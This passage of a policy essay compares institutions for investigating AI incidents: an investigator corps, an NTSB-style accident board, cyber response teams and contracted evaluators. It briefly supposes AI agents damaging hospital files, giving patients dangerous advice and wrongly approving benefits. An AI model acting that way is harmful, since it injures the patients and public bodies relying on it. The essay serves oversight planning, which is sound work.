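The corps with 40 incidents a year could manage the large event alongside its ordinary work. The corps with 200 would have a backlog of about 36 cases by the end. A heavier workload therefore gives officers more practice but leaves less room for an emergency, unless the corps can put off routine cases. CDC could put off many Epi-Aids, because a study of tobacco sales, for example, can wait. Incidents in which evidence disappears within days would be harder to put off.

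The corps would run out of officers sooner if an event hit many organisations at once. With three officers at each site, 60 officers could cover 20 sites. If a popular agent began damaging files at 200 hospitals, the corps could visit a tenth of them. Those visits might be enough to find the cause, since every hospital would be running much the same software. CDC learned a great deal about COVID-19 from a small number of nursing homes. But the corps would not have enough officers to help the other 180 hospitals recover.

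### An accident board

An accident board would have the strongest claim to independence. *Beyond Training* stresses that aviation keeps the airlines, the regulator and the investigators separate. The NTSB doesn't run an airline or write the safety rules, so it can criticise both the companies and the government. Its investigators can also make a career of the work, which avoids much of the problem of two-year trainees hoping for a job.

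The NTSB gets plenty of practice too. In one budget request, it said it was leading or supporting investigations of more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents. It can also issue recommendations before it finishes an investigation. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB held a three-day hearing that summer and concluded the investigation a year after the crash.

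Within a year, though, a developer might have withdrawn the model. A board that only recommends also can't make anyone follow its advice. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that since 2008 the NTSB had been recommending equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In February 2026 Congress was still arguing about whether to require it.

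The closest American precedent for an AI board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, is discouraging. It brought officials and private experts together to examine major cybersecurity failures. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on what the board had achieved and what Congress should expect of it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that one witness, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, wanted the board to have subpoena power because companies had profits to protect. The article also said conflicts of interest would be hard to remove, since experts move between government and industry. Trump dismissed the board's members in early 2025. Four senators asked for the board to be restored that May, according to MLex's *Democratic US senators call on DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025).

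Markey's bill would give a new board subpoena power. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them. That might make the board more respected, but it would not keep politics out of the appointments. The ROOT CAUSE Act would require a majority board vote for each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. That seems sensible for a major inquiry but too slow for dozens of small ones.

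### Computer emergency response teams

Computer emergency response teams help organisations contain and recover from attacks on their systems. Carnegie Mellon University opened the first in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. Many governments and large companies now have one.

The best argument for using cybersecurity response teams is that they already exist. They take calls at any hour, work for the victim and handle ordinary attacks all the time, so they already have the regular work that an AI corps would have to create. When an agent is still inside a hospital's network, the hospital needs somebody who can get it out, and finding out why the agent acted as it did can wait until the next day. Teaching these teams about AI would probably be quicker than building a new organisation. The BRIDGE AI Act, a companion to the ROOT CAUSE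 Act, would start a trial programme at CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories.

CISA's budget may limit how much work it can take on. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that senators proposed giving the agency about $2.68 billion for 2027 and protecting its staffing. CISA already has many duties, and one congressman has asked whether it has enough people to keep up with new threats.

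A response team also works mainly from the victim's side, so it can establish how an agent got in but usually can't see the agent's instructions or test the model again. Many AI incidents involve no break-in. If a hospital's AI system gives dangerous advice to patients, a team trained in network security may not know where to begin.

### Contracted independent evaluators

Organisations such as METR already have people who can study a model's behaviour, and they can hire without federal pay caps. They also have experience of real investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that needed answers next month would do better to call them than to start recruiting a corps.

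Congress could also strengthen outside evaluators' position. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The largest, roughly five companies, would also have to keep a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously, so they could no longer choose to do without evaluators.

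The company might still choose and pay its evaluator, as most companies do with financial auditors. An evaluator that depended on one of five possible clients would have a strong reason to keep it happy. The law could reduce this problem by having a public body assign evaluators or by requiring companies to change them every few years.

Capacity is another weakness. Representative Josh Gottheimer, arguing for his own bill, said that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of new models. The teams at OpenAI and Anthropic were indeed very small. Contracting doesn't create more experts, so a major incident at one company could take evaluators away from the others.

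### Work that suits a corps

A corps would be most useful for incidents too small for a board to investigate and too puzzling for a response team to explain. Suppose a city's AI agent begins approving benefits for people who don't qualify. The city can switch the agent off but may have nobody who can find out why it happened. A board would be unlikely to open a case, and the developer's evaluators have a different job. Two or three officers could visit, preserve the logs, ask other cities whether they had seen the same problem, and give the developer a clear description of it. A beginner's mistakes would also matter less in cases this small.

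A corps would be better able to compare AI companies than contracted evaluators, if its officers worked with many companies and could legally share what they learned. Such comparisons might show that what looks like one developer's mistake is a common fault. A corps would also increase the number of trained investigators, which neither a reserve nor a contract does. Even graduates who left for industry would know how to recognise an incident and whom to call.

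The corps would be a poor choice for containing an attack in progress, because response teams are faster and have the right tools. It would also struggle to hold a powerful company to account after a disaster, because that requires legal powers, experienced lawyers and investigators who don't expect to seek a job at the company soon afterwards. Two-year officers would often know less than the developer's staff or a specialist evaluator when researching why training produced a particular behaviour.

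A corps could avoid some of these weaknesses if it were part of an accident board, much as the EIS is part of CDC. The board's permanent investigators would supervise the officers and lead the major inquiries, and its subpoena power would support their requests for evidence. Hosts might see every officer as an informant for the board, so the rules on officers' notes would have to be clear from the start. If there were 40 incidents a year, an illustrative figure, each officer would get much more practice in a corps of 15 than in a corps of 60, but in a large emergency the board would have to call on a reserve that it had already tested.
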